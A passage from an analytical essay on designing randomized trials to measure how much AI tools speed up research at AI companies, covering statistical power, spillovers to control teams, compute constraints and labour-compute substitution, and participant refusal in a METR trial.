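where n is the number of teams in each group, s is the standard deviation of log output across teams, and R is the ratio of output with the tool to output without it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect in either direction when there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%.

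Suppose s is 1, a wide spread in which the middle 95% of teams cover a fiftyfold range. The formula then simplifies to n = 15.7 / (ln R)². With 20 teams per group, (ln R)² is 0.785, so ln R is 0.886 and R is 2.4. A trial of 40 teams could reliably detect an effect only if the tool multiplied output by at least 2.4.

Data from before the trial can make it much more sensitive. If teams' earlier output has a correlation of 0.7 with their later output, it accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in later output. Adjusting for it leaves 51%, so a trial with the same 40 teams can detect a factor of 1.9.

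| Effect to detect | Teams per group, no earlier data | Teams per group, earlier output correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33 | 17 |
| 1.5 times | 96 | 49 |
| 1.2 times | 473 | 241 |

A trial that compared ordinary averages instead of logs would need about 175 teams per group to detect a factor of 1.5, even with log-normal output, which has milder tails than the Bing data. The table also assumes the same spread in both groups, but Chan and colleagues suggest that AI tools could widen the gaps between researchers. If the tool raised s to 1.5 among treated teams, the trial would need 156 teams per group instead of 96.

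Trials need even more participants to show who benefits most. The economists originally planned to recruit 128 people, enough to detect an average effect of half a standard deviation. The amended plan raises this to 504 so that they can test whether the effect differs between PhD students and junior economists. Detecting a difference between two equal halves of a sample takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. An AI developer would need the same fourfold increase to compare the gains of senior and junior teams.

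Ten teams per group would be enough to detect a fourfold effect, so such a trial could probably confirm or refute gains as large as those Anthropic's staff have reported, if some teams were willing to work without AI. But it would have little chance of distinguishing an uplift of 1.5 from none.

### How uneven is research output?

The results depend heavily on s, and none of the evidence measures it for teams at an AI developer. The closest data are on scientific papers. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. These ratios fitted a log-normal distribution with a variance of 1.3, which corresponds to an s of 1.14. Evans, Hopkins and Kaube (2011), in *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts*, found about the same variance among reasonably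 well-cited papers from a single institute, which is more like a single company. With this value of s, 20 teams per group could detect only a factor of 2.7, and detecting a factor of 1.5 would take 125 teams per group.

Variation between papers is a rough guide to variation between teams. A team that produces several results a year averages out some of the luck, so its output should vary less than single papers do. On the other hand, both fits leave out papers with very few citations. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) found that the most-cited papers have more citations than a log-normal distribution predicts. The review *Science of science* (2022) also describes a later finding that the distributions still differ between some fields. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957)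 found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. A developer could estimate s far better from its own teams' records before deciding how large a trial to run.

### A precedent from advertising

Advertisers had the same problem even with millions of participants. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomized experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms showed online adverts to only some people. People bought rarely but spent a lot when they did, so the standard deviation of sales per person was typically ten times the average.

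In the worked example, a retailer's customers spend an average of $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the adverts have to raise sales by 35 cents per person, or 5%, which is only 0.0047 standard deviations. An experiment with a million people in each group would almost certainly detect that effect, but one with 100,000 in each group would miss it 74% of the time.

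The easiest question Lewis and Rao considered was whether a campaign had any effect on sales. The median campaign would have needed to be nine times as large to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times as large to distinguish a 10% return. The published version, Lewis and Rao (2015), *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, reports that the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide.

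An AI developer is looking for an effect much larger than 5%, but it has perhaps dozens of teams instead of millions of customers. Lewis and Rao's warning that low-powered tests tend to exaggerate the effects they detect applies in both cases. Suppose a tool really multiplies output by 1.5, and a developer tests it with 20 teams per group, an s of 1 and no earlier data. The trial has only a 25% chance of detecting the effect. An estimate must be at least 1.86 to be statistically significant, and the average significant estimate is about 2.2. If developers published only their significant results, readers would greatly overestimate the tool's effect.

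### The cost of assigning whole teams

Companies often assign whole teams so that controls don't benefit from a teammate's tool, but this costs power. Members of a team share a manager, a project and a codebase, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and a tenth member adds less information than a person from another team would. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

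where m is the number of people in each team and ρ is the share of the variation in output that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. A company with eight such teams has 80 people, but for statistical purposes they are worth only about 29 people assigned individually.

Suppose the standard deviation of log output across individuals is 1. Detecting a factor of 1.5 would take 96 people per group with individual assignment. Assigning whole teams would take 2.8 times as many people, or 27 teams of ten per group. Adding teams helps much more than making them larger. Even with teams of a hundred, the trial would need 20 teams per group, because adding members doesn't average out what a team has in common.

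The trial needs 27 teams here, rather than the 96 in the earlier calculation, because averaging over ten partly independent people reduces the spread between teams from 1 to about 0.5. This smaller spread would be realistic for code output, but much less realistic if each team's value came from one or two discoveries.

### When there are only a few teams

Measuring each team several times is probably the best way to gain power without adding teams. Suppose a company has quarterly figures for the year before the trial and the year after it starts, and the correlation between any two quarters is 0.7. If s is 1 for each quarter, the smallest effect that 20 teams per group could detect would be a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.9 using one quarter before and one after. Most of this gain comes from the earlier figures. Averaging the four later quarters alone would reduce the variance by only 22%,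 because a team that does well in one quarter tends to do well in the others. Lewis and Rao make the same point about sales: extra weeks add less information when each customer's purchases are correlated over time, but the same correlation makes past sales a better control.

The gain would be smaller in practice, because quarters further apart are usually less alike and teams merge or change projects. The company could compare teams with themselves by giving each team the tool in some periods and not in others, but what teams learned with the tool would carry over into the periods without it.

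A company can take stratification further by matching teams into pairs with similar earlier output and flipping a coin within each pair. But with very few teams, pairing can make a randomization test, such as Fisher's method, less useful. Four pairs allow only 16 possible draws. Even if the treated team does better in every pair, a tool with no effect would produce a result this extreme in either direction 2 times in 16, or 12.5% of the time, so eight teams in four pairs can't give a significant result at the 5% level. The stratified draw in the eight-team example has 36 possible outcomes and can't either, because its smallest possible p-value is 5.6%, slightly above the threshold. The unrestricted draw has 70 possible outcomes and can reach 2.9%.

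With twelve teams in six pairs, the result can be significant only if the treated team outperforms its partner in every pair. If pairing on earlier output removes 49% of the variance, the tool would have to multiply output by about 6 to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The company would do better to choose the six treated teams at random from all twelve, which allows 924 possible assignments, and adjust for earlier output afterwards. It could then detect roughly a fourfold effect.

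## What happens when AI's benefits reach the control group?

The sample size calculations so far assume that giving the tool to some teams doesn't change the other teams' output. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, give infectious disease as a case where it fails, because vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. It also fails in a research company, because teams run the same code and build on one another's results.

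Suppose each team would finish 10 experiments a quarter if nobody in the company had the AI tool. Teams given the tool finish 15, a gain of 50%. But they also improve software that everyone uses, which raises the control teams' output to 12. The company compares 15 with 12 and finds a gain of only 25%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because the treatment changes the control group.

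### Six routes between teams

| Route | Example | Controls' output | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A treated team speeds up the training code that every team runs | Rises | Too small |
| Evaluation tools and data | A treated team builds a test set that controls also use | Rises | Too small |
| Results | A treated team finds that a method fails, so controls don't try it | Rises | Too small |
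| Colleagues | A treated engineer finds a bug in a control team's code with an AI agent | Rises | Too small |
| Models | Controls run experiments on a model that treated teams improved | Rises | Too small |
| Review and repair | Controls check and fix code that treated teams wrote with AI | Falls | Too large |

AI's benefits can reach the control group through some of these routes before a trial starts. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google. A control team there would build on AI-written code from the first day, even if none of its members used an AI tool during the trial.

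The last route can slow the control group down instead of helping it. Programmers interviewed and surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-assisted colleagues send them more and larger changes to review, which tires them and cuts into their other work. Of those surveyed, 62% agreed that reviewing feels less like mentoring than it used to, and 19% disagreed. A control team could therefore lose time to reviewing and also get less advice from colleagues.

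*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of this burden in Microsoft's open-source projects. When Copilot came out as a preview in 2021, it officially supported only some programming languages, so the study used difference-in-differences to compare projects in those languages with projects in others. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The core contributors reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own commits fell by 19%.

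The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole fall in core contributors' coding. Assuming each review took as long as before, a 6.5% increase in reviews would displace 19% of their coding only if they already spent about three-quarters of their time on reviews. They could also use Copilot themselves, so they aren't a control group like one in a trial. But the study makes it plausible that one group's AI use can lower another group's output.

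If reviewing cut the controls' output from 10 experiments to 9, and AI affected them in no other way, the company would compare 15 with 9 and measure a gain of 67%. If the controls also benefited from the shared improvements, they would finish 10.8 experiments, and the measured gain would be 39%. A company therefore can't treat its estimate as a lower bound unless it knows which routes matter most.

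### Using the tool, or using what it made

A control can also break the rules and use the tool. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how much AI helps people. The paper calls it contamination, a form of noncompliance, when controls get access to the AI itself, and spillover when the effects of AI reach them indirectly, through shared strategies or joint work. One expert expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients who don't get the drug usually have no other way to obtain it.

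A control engineer's usage log shows when she opens the AI agent herself, which is noncompliance, but not when she runs a library that a treated team wrote with the agent. Some of the experts' remedies, such as monitoring and an amnesty for people who admit to using AI, therefore catch only noncompliance. A control who asks a treated colleague to run the agent for her falls in between, and the company should decide before the trial how to count such cases.

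Paskov and colleagues also describe keeping the groups physically apart by recruiting people from different places or scheduling the groups at different times. This is easy in a short laboratory study. The experts saw a trade-off, since longer trials in real workplaces are more realistic but give AI's effects more time and more ways to spread. Only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company.

### Assigning connected teams together

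The most common remedy is to put teams that share a lot of work into the same group and assign the whole group to treatment or control. A company can find these groups from its records of whose code each team runs and who reviews whose changes.

Suppose a company has 40 teams in ten divisions of four, and 80% of each team's links to other teams stay inside its division. About half of a control team's links lead to treated teams if the company assigns teams separately, but only about a tenth do if it assigns whole divisions. If the spillover shrinks in proportion, controls gain about 4% instead of 20%, and the measured gain rises from 25% to 44%, much closer to the true 50%.

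This reduces precision, just as assigning whole teams instead of individuals does. Suppose, as before, that the spread of log output across teams is 1 and the correlation between earlier and later output is 0.7. Suppose also that the remaining differences have a correlation of 0.2 within divisions. The table shows what to expect from each design.

| | Teams assigned separately | Whole divisions assigned |
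|---|---|---|
| Average measured gain | 25% | 44% |
| Typical 95% interval | −21% to 97% | −26% to 178% |
| Chance of detecting an effect | 16% | 20% |

The interval is much wider with whole divisions, but the chance of detecting an effect is slightly higher, because less of the effect leaks into the control group. With a correlation of 0.5 within divisions, that chance would fall to about 15% and the advantage would disappear. Either trial alone would probably miss the effect. Repeating a trial with new teams, or pooling the results of several trials, would reduce the random error but not the leakage, so a company that plans a series of trials has more reason to separate its groups.

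A shared codebase makes separation harder than in this example. The teams that maintain the training and evaluation code work with everyone, so they don't belong to any one division. The company could leave them out of the lottery and keep them on older AI tools. This would block the main way AI's benefits reach the control group, but the trial then couldn't measure what AI adds by improving infrastructure, which may be a large part of its value. Alternatively, the company could give the control group a frozen copy of the code from before the trial. The control group would then also miss improvements that the treated teams would have made without the AI tool, so the trial would overstate the tool's effect.

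A company can also separate the groups with buffer teams, which the analysis excludes because they sit between the treated and control teams. Suppose eight teams, A to H, form a chain in which each shares code only with its neighbours. The company could compare A, B and C with F, G and H, and ignore D and E. But a coin flip would then decide only which end of the chain gets the tool, so Fisher's method would have only two possible draws. Both give a gap of the same size, so no result could be significant. If every team uses the same code, no team is far enough from the others to serve as a control.

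### Recording exposure

A company can allow spillovers and record which control teams they could have reached. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013) develops this approach for social networks, where people don't fall into separate groups. In a company, the analyst could sort teams into those with the tool, those without it that use code from a team that has it, and those with neither the tool nor such code. Because a lottery assigns the tool, the analyst can calculate each team's chance of ending up in each category and give more weight to teams that had a smaller chance of ending up in theirs.

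This works only if every team could have ended up in every category. Suppose four of eight teams get the tool. If a control team uses code from one other team, the chance that this supplier is also a control is 3 in 7. With two suppliers, the chance that both are controls is 1 in 7, and with three, the chance that all are controls is 1 in 35. With four suppliers it is zero, because there are only three other control teams. In a company where every team uses code from most of the others, there may be no unexposed controls.

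The analyst also has to know which links between teams matter. Software records show whose code a team runs, but they don't capture conversations, such as someone mentioning a failed experiment at lunch.

A company can more simply measure how much control teams benefit from shared improvements alone. When a treated team finishes an improvement that other teams can use, the company could release it to a random half of the control teams a month before the rest. The gap between the two halves would show how much these improvements help control teams, though AI wouldn't be responsible for all of that help, since some of the improvements would have been made without it.

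### Varying the share treated

In a two-stage design, a first lottery decides what share of each group gets the tool, and a second decides who within the group gets it. Hudgens and Halloran use this design to define four effects. In the table below, half of the teams in some divisions have the tool. Those teams finish 15 experiments, and the teams without it in the same divisions finish 12. In divisions where nobody has the tool, teams finish 10.

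| Effect | Comparison | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Teams with and without the tool in half-treated divisions | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Indirect | Teams without the tool in half-treated and untreated divisions | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Total | Teams with the tool and teams in untreated divisions | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Overall | All teams in half-treated divisions and in untreated ones | 13.5 − 10 = 3.5 |

An ordinary trial that mixes treated and control teams measures only the direct effect, the 25% gain from the start of this section. This helps the company decide whether to give one more team a licence. To learn what a full rollout would do, the company also needs some divisions in which every team has the tool.

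Indirect effects can be large. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) examines a trial that sent letters to students' homes to improve attendance. In homes with several eligible students, a lottery picked one to be the subject of the letters. Also counting the other students' attendance lowered the cost of an extra school day from about $5 to about $3, so the spillover added about two-thirds as many days as the direct effect on the letters' subjects.

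Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, work out how many groups should have each share of their members treated, a share they call the saturation. In one of their examples, people treated for intestinal worms soon catch them again if most of their neighbours are infected. Treated and untreated people in the same village therefore end up about equally healthy, whatever the share treated. The direct effect, which is the gap between them, is misleadingly small, because treating everyone would work. Similarly, an AI tool that mainly improved shared code would leave almost no gap between treated and control teams but bring the company a large gain. The direct effect can also overstate the overall benefit. A job training scheme may only move a fixed number of jobs from untrained to trained people, and AI could likewise move a fixed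 supply of compute between teams.

Each extra question a trial is designed to answer makes its estimates less precise. Baird and colleagues calculated standard errors for 100 groups of ten people, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. The next table converts these standard errors into the smallest effect a trial could detect with 80% power if log output has a standard deviation of 1, and applies the same formula to a company with ten groups.

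| Design | Effect on people with the tool, 100 groups | The same, 10 groups | Spillover to colleagues without it, 100 groups | The same, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or none of each group | 1.28 times | 2.2 times | Not measured | Not measured |
| Half of some groups, none of the rest | 1.31 times | 2.4 times | 1.31 times | 2.4 times |
| Five shares, from none to all | 1.37 times | 2.7 times | 1.40 times | 2.9 times |

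With ten groups, the trial could reliably detect spillovers only if they more than doubled the controls' output. Even the half-or-none design would need about 220 groups, or 2,200 people, to detect the 20% spillover in the example.

Another obstacle, besides size, is Baird and colleagues' assumption that spillovers stay inside each group. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a two-stage trial in Honduras, makes the same assumption about villages, which is reasonable because families mostly influence others who live nearby. But a company with one codebase is more like a single village. If treated divisions also help the divisions where nobody has the tool, the estimates of the indirect, total and overall effects will all be wrong.

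Baird and colleagues note that researchers can test the assumption. A company could check whether output rose more in untreated divisions that use a lot of treated teams' code than in those that use little. With only ten divisions, though, this test would detect only very large spillovers. A two-stage design therefore suits a developer with many fairly independent product groups much better than one whose researchers all work on the same model.

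### Gains that every team shares

Some spillovers reach treated and control teams equally, so dividing the company differently can't remove them. The most important one probably comes from the models themselves. The Indian Express reports that unreleased internal models are behind Anthropic's acceleration. If earlier AI tools helped build those models, a control team that runs its experiments on them benefits from AI even if its members use no AI tools.

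Suppose such a model makes every team's experiments 1.3 times as productive. The treated teams' output rises from 15 to 19.5 and the controls' from 12 to 15.6, so the measured gain is still 25%. But the treated teams would produce 1.95 times as much as they would at a company that had never used AI. Blocking every spillover during the trial would raise the measured gain only to 50%, because both groups would still have the better model.

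The same applies to AI-written code that was in use before the trial, to lessons staff have already learned from AI-assisted experiments, and to open-source software and published research that people elsewhere produced with AI. The company can't take these away from a random half of its teams. A trial could in principle assign AI to whole companies instead, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they learn from one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

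## Why can a team's gain differ from the company's acceleration?

Even if treated teams' work never reached the control group, a team's uplift could differ greatly from the company's research acceleration. One reason is that AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a ten-week project, and an AI tool halves the coding time. A trial on coding tasks alone would measure an uplift of 2, but the whole project would still take eight weeks, two for coding and six for everything else, which is a speedup of 1.25.

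Each further improvement in the tool also saves less time. Coding now takes up a quarter of the project's time, so halving it again shortens the project by an eighth, a speedup of 1.14 times.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar arithmetic to the methods that researchers are trying to improve. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute in a training run, making one of them ten times as efficient improves the efficiency of the whole run by a factor of only 1.8. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also speeds up the steps that hold the rest back. A trial conducted during a spurt would measure a gain that doesn't last.

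### A hundred experiments a week

A company whose projects all ran 1.25 times as fast would finish 25% more of them, but only if it had enough compute. Suppose it can run 100 experiments a week, and the treated and control teams used to run 50 each. With an AI agent, the treated teams submit 100 experiments a week, while the control teams still submit 50. The company's scheduling software divides compute in proportion to submissions, so the treated teams run 67 experiments and the control teams run 33, still 100 in total.

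The treated teams now run twice as many experiments as the controls, but the company still runs 100 a week because the treated teams gained 17 and the controls lost 17. The company could detect this by checking whether the controls' output fell when the trial began. Recording how much compute each group uses would also help, and Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute among the measures that companies could track fairly easily.

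Running the agents also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If the agents in the example took a tenth of the company's compute, the total would fall to 90 experiments, but the treated teams would still run twice as many as the controls.

### Jobs at other people's expense

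Programmes that help people find work face the same problem, because they may only change who gets a job. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) tested this in France, where private agencies gave intensive help to young, educated people who had been out of work for months. The study used a two-stage design, offering help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers in each of 235 local areas.

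The areas with no programme show what happens to people who neither get help nor compete with those who do. Crépon and colleagues presented earlier results in slides from 2012, including the chance of having a durable fixed-term contract after six months. The table gives the differences in percentage points for people who were unemployed at the start.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +5.1 | +1.6 |
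| Not offered help, compared with areas without the programme | −3.9 | +0.8 |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the programme | +1.2 | +2.4 |

An ordinary trial would have measured only the first row. For men, it would have found a gain of 5.1 points, although most of that came from losses among men who were not offered the programme. Men who were offered it gained only 1.2 points, with an interval from about −1.3 to 3.7. The researchers found no such losses among women and called the difference surprising. In the later working paper, Crépon and colleagues concluded that the gains were temporary and that the programme had very little net benefit.

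The losses were worse where jobs were scarce. If compute works the same way, a trial will overstate the company's gain most when the queue for compute is longest, such as in the weeks before a large training run. An AI developer also has no equivalent of the French areas without the programme, because all its teams usually share one pool of compute.

### Separate quotas

A company can create that equivalent by giving each group its own compute. In the example, the treated teams and the controls would each get 50 experiments a week, however many jobs they submitted. The treated teams could then do better only by learning more from each experiment, and their gain would not reduce the number of experiments the controls could run.

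Quotas also prevent the company from moving compute to its best ideas. Suppose the treated and control groups each have five teams, each team runs ten experiments a week, and an experiment is normally worth one unit of progress. The tool leads one treated team to an idea whose experiments are worth four units each. With fixed quotas, the treated group produces 80 units a week and the control group 50, a gain of 60%. If the treated group could move ten experiments from its other teams to the team with the good idea, it would produce 110 units, a gain of 120%.

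The company can capture some of this by setting a compute quota for each group instead of each team, and letting each group divide its quota as it likes. But each group can still choose only among its own five teams' ideas, whereas after a full rollout the company could choose among all ten teams' ideas and move compute from any team.

### Labour and compute

How much a company gains from faster researchers depends on how well their labour can substitute for compute. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. With equal weights on research compute (C) and labour (L), a common version is

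output = (½ × Cʳ + ½ × Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

C and L are both 1 before the tool arrives. L stands for effective labour, so it doubles if the tool makes everyone's own work twice as fast. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L.

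Suppose effective labour doubles and compute stays the same. If σ is 1, output rises by a factor of √2, or 1.41. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and output rises by a factor of 1/(½ + ¼), or 1.33. The next table adds larger increases in labour and two other elasticities.

| σ | Labour doubled | Labour multiplied by ten | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No limit |
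| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.61 | No limit |

The elasticity matters little when labour doubles, unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for larger increases. If the elasticity is below 1, compute eventually limits output, though the limit can be far above current output. In Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the elasticity is about 0.83, and unlimited labour would speed up AI software progress about 30 times.

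The company's acceleration also depends on the weights of compute and labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute's weight is about two-thirds, because that is roughly its share of research spending, and a company that allocates its money well will spend more on the input that adds more. With that weight and an elasticity of 1, doubling labour multiplies output by only 1.26. Even the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would multiply output by only 2.3.

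The same formula shows how quotas change the result of a trial. Suppose the tool doubles the treated teams' effective labour and, as in the 67-to-33 example, they draw twice as much compute from a shared pool as the controls do. The next table compares the gain the trial would measure with the gain to the company.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain, shared pool | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Measured gain, separate quotas | 1.41 | 1.33 |
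| Company's gain, half of teams treated, shared pool | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Company's gain, all teams treated | 1.41 | 1.33 |

With a shared pool of compute, the treated teams have twice the labour and twice the compute of the controls, so they produce twice as much whatever the elasticity. The trial therefore can't show whether compute is limiting the company's output. With quotas, the measured gain equals the company's gain from a full rollout, provided the teams are alike and don't affect one another in other ways.

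### Two answers from the same companies

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other.

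In this version, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best, and those models kept growing. A second version therefore replaces total compute with the number of such experiments the company can afford. The price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of compute fell. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

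Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and it can't be determined from the data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would bias both estimates only if the true ratio changed from year to year. The bias would be especially serious for the second estimate, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

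Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others. It calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive and examines when progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. For that to happen, by the paper's rough calculation, a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The threshold is 15% because one point corresponds to roughly 15% better training efficiency, and training efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort.

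Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. If the benefit has since grown to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff once reported, the average growth is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. The figure also describes people's own productivity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research output, which is about 4% per point. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest models' effect.

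In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calculation "very loose" and write that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming. This fits METR's tentative finding of no clear bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Assigning staff and compute by lot

Companies could learn more by running experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing both labour and compute across teams. A company could give some teams twice the staff, some twice the compute, some both and some neither. Teams with twice as much of both would produce twice as much at either an elasticity of 1 or 0.5. The two separate gains would multiply to give this joint gain if the elasticity is 1 (1.41 × 1.41 ≈ 2), but would fall short of it if the elasticity is 0.5 (1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 1.78).

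Doubling labour is too small a change for this purpose. Even if a company knew the weights were equal, it would have to distinguish a gain of 1.41 from one of 1.33. That would take about 4,500 teams per group if log output had a spread of 1 across teams and the company had no earlier data. With ten times the labour, the predicted gains are 3.16 and 1.82, and about 50 teams per group would be enough. Cutting compute to a tenth would be equally informative.

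A company can't give a team ten times the staff for three months, but it could give the team many more AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in such an experiment. The company would then need to know how much human work the agents replace, which is part of what it wants to find out.

Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers would have to imagine work they have never seen, as staff do in productivity polls. But the answers would at least show whether managers think compute is what limits progress, and the company could compare them with the results of a small experiment.

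### When everyone has the tool

A full rollout can also bring a larger gain than a partial one, because a company can reorganize its work once everyone has the tool. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, AI added little to the work of pairs at Procter & Gamble, but one person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. A trial that gave AI to half of a company's existing pairs would probably find a small gain. If the company gave everyone AI and split up the pairs, it could work on twice as many problems at about the same quality, assuming the result from a one-day workshop holds for longer projects.

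Some tools also become more useful as more teams share them. Suppose an agent reads teams' experiment records and warns when two teams are about to test the same idea. Ten teams form 45 pairs that could duplicate each other's work, but if only five teams use the agent, it covers just ten of those pairs. AI could also help a company choose which experiments to run, but in a partial rollout it can't cancel a control team's weak experiment to make room for a better one.

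A full rollout can increase duplication, for instance if every team asks the same model for ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents duplication with an exponent, λ, on research output. If λ is 0.7, multiplying output by 1.41 multiplies the speed of progress by only 1.27. One treated team that doubles its effort adds little duplication, so a small trial would miss most of this loss. Some discoveries also depend on earlier ones, and Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

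### Randomizing whole companies

A trial that assigned AI to whole companies would include all these effects, because each company has its own compute and can reorganize as it likes. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning ran a company-level trial with 515 startups, described in their working paper *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), but it tested reorganization rather than access to AI. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, all the startups received AI models, credits to use them and technical training. The treated startups also saw case studies of companies that had reorganized their work around AI, while the controls attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

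The treated startups found 44% more uses for AI than the controls and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment but no fewer staff. Two companies with the same tools can therefore get very different results, and it would have been hard to infer the difference in revenue from a count of tasks.

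The revenue figure is less certain than you might expect from the number of startups. The largest gains were among the top tenth, only about 50 companies, so a few successes could account for much of the average. The sums can also be small. One of the startups described as a success went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. Some of the new customers may also have come from competitors, as with the jobs in France, though startups spread around the world probably compete less than job seekers in one town.

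There are too few frontier developers for a sample like this. If six took part, there would be only 20 ways to choose three for the treatment group. Even if all three treated developers outperformed all three controls, chance alone would separate the groups this completely, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time if the tool had no effect. A developer that believed the tool worked would also have a strong reason to refuse to join the control group.

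Researchers could recruit hundreds of smaller AI companies instead, but these have much less compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling effective labour multiplies output by 1.33 at the developer in the earlier example, but by only 1.11 at a company with a quarter as much compute per researcher.

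## What if researchers will not work without AI?

Like companies, programmers who dislike working without AI have a reason to avoid the control group. By late 2025, so many were refusing to work without it that they undermined a METR trial. METR had started the trial in August 2025 to update its earlier finding that AI slowed open-source programmers down, and Becker and colleagues reported the results on 24 February 2026.

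The new trial had 57 programmers, ten from the first trial and 47 new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again decided at random whether to allow AI for each one.

The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The two groups don't clearly differ either, since a gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

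In the first trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer. After talking to participants, METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but it calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### The missing programmers and tasks

METR's main concern was who took part in its trial. A growing share of programmers said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves, so the trial tended to miss the people who expected the most from AI.

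METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay makes refusals to work without AI more common, because someone who expects to lose a lot by it needs more money to agree. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals. But both the pay and the tools changed between the two trials, so the data can't separate their effects.

When METR surveyed the programmers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Random assignment balances only the tasks that programmers submit, so it provides no information about the ones they leave out.

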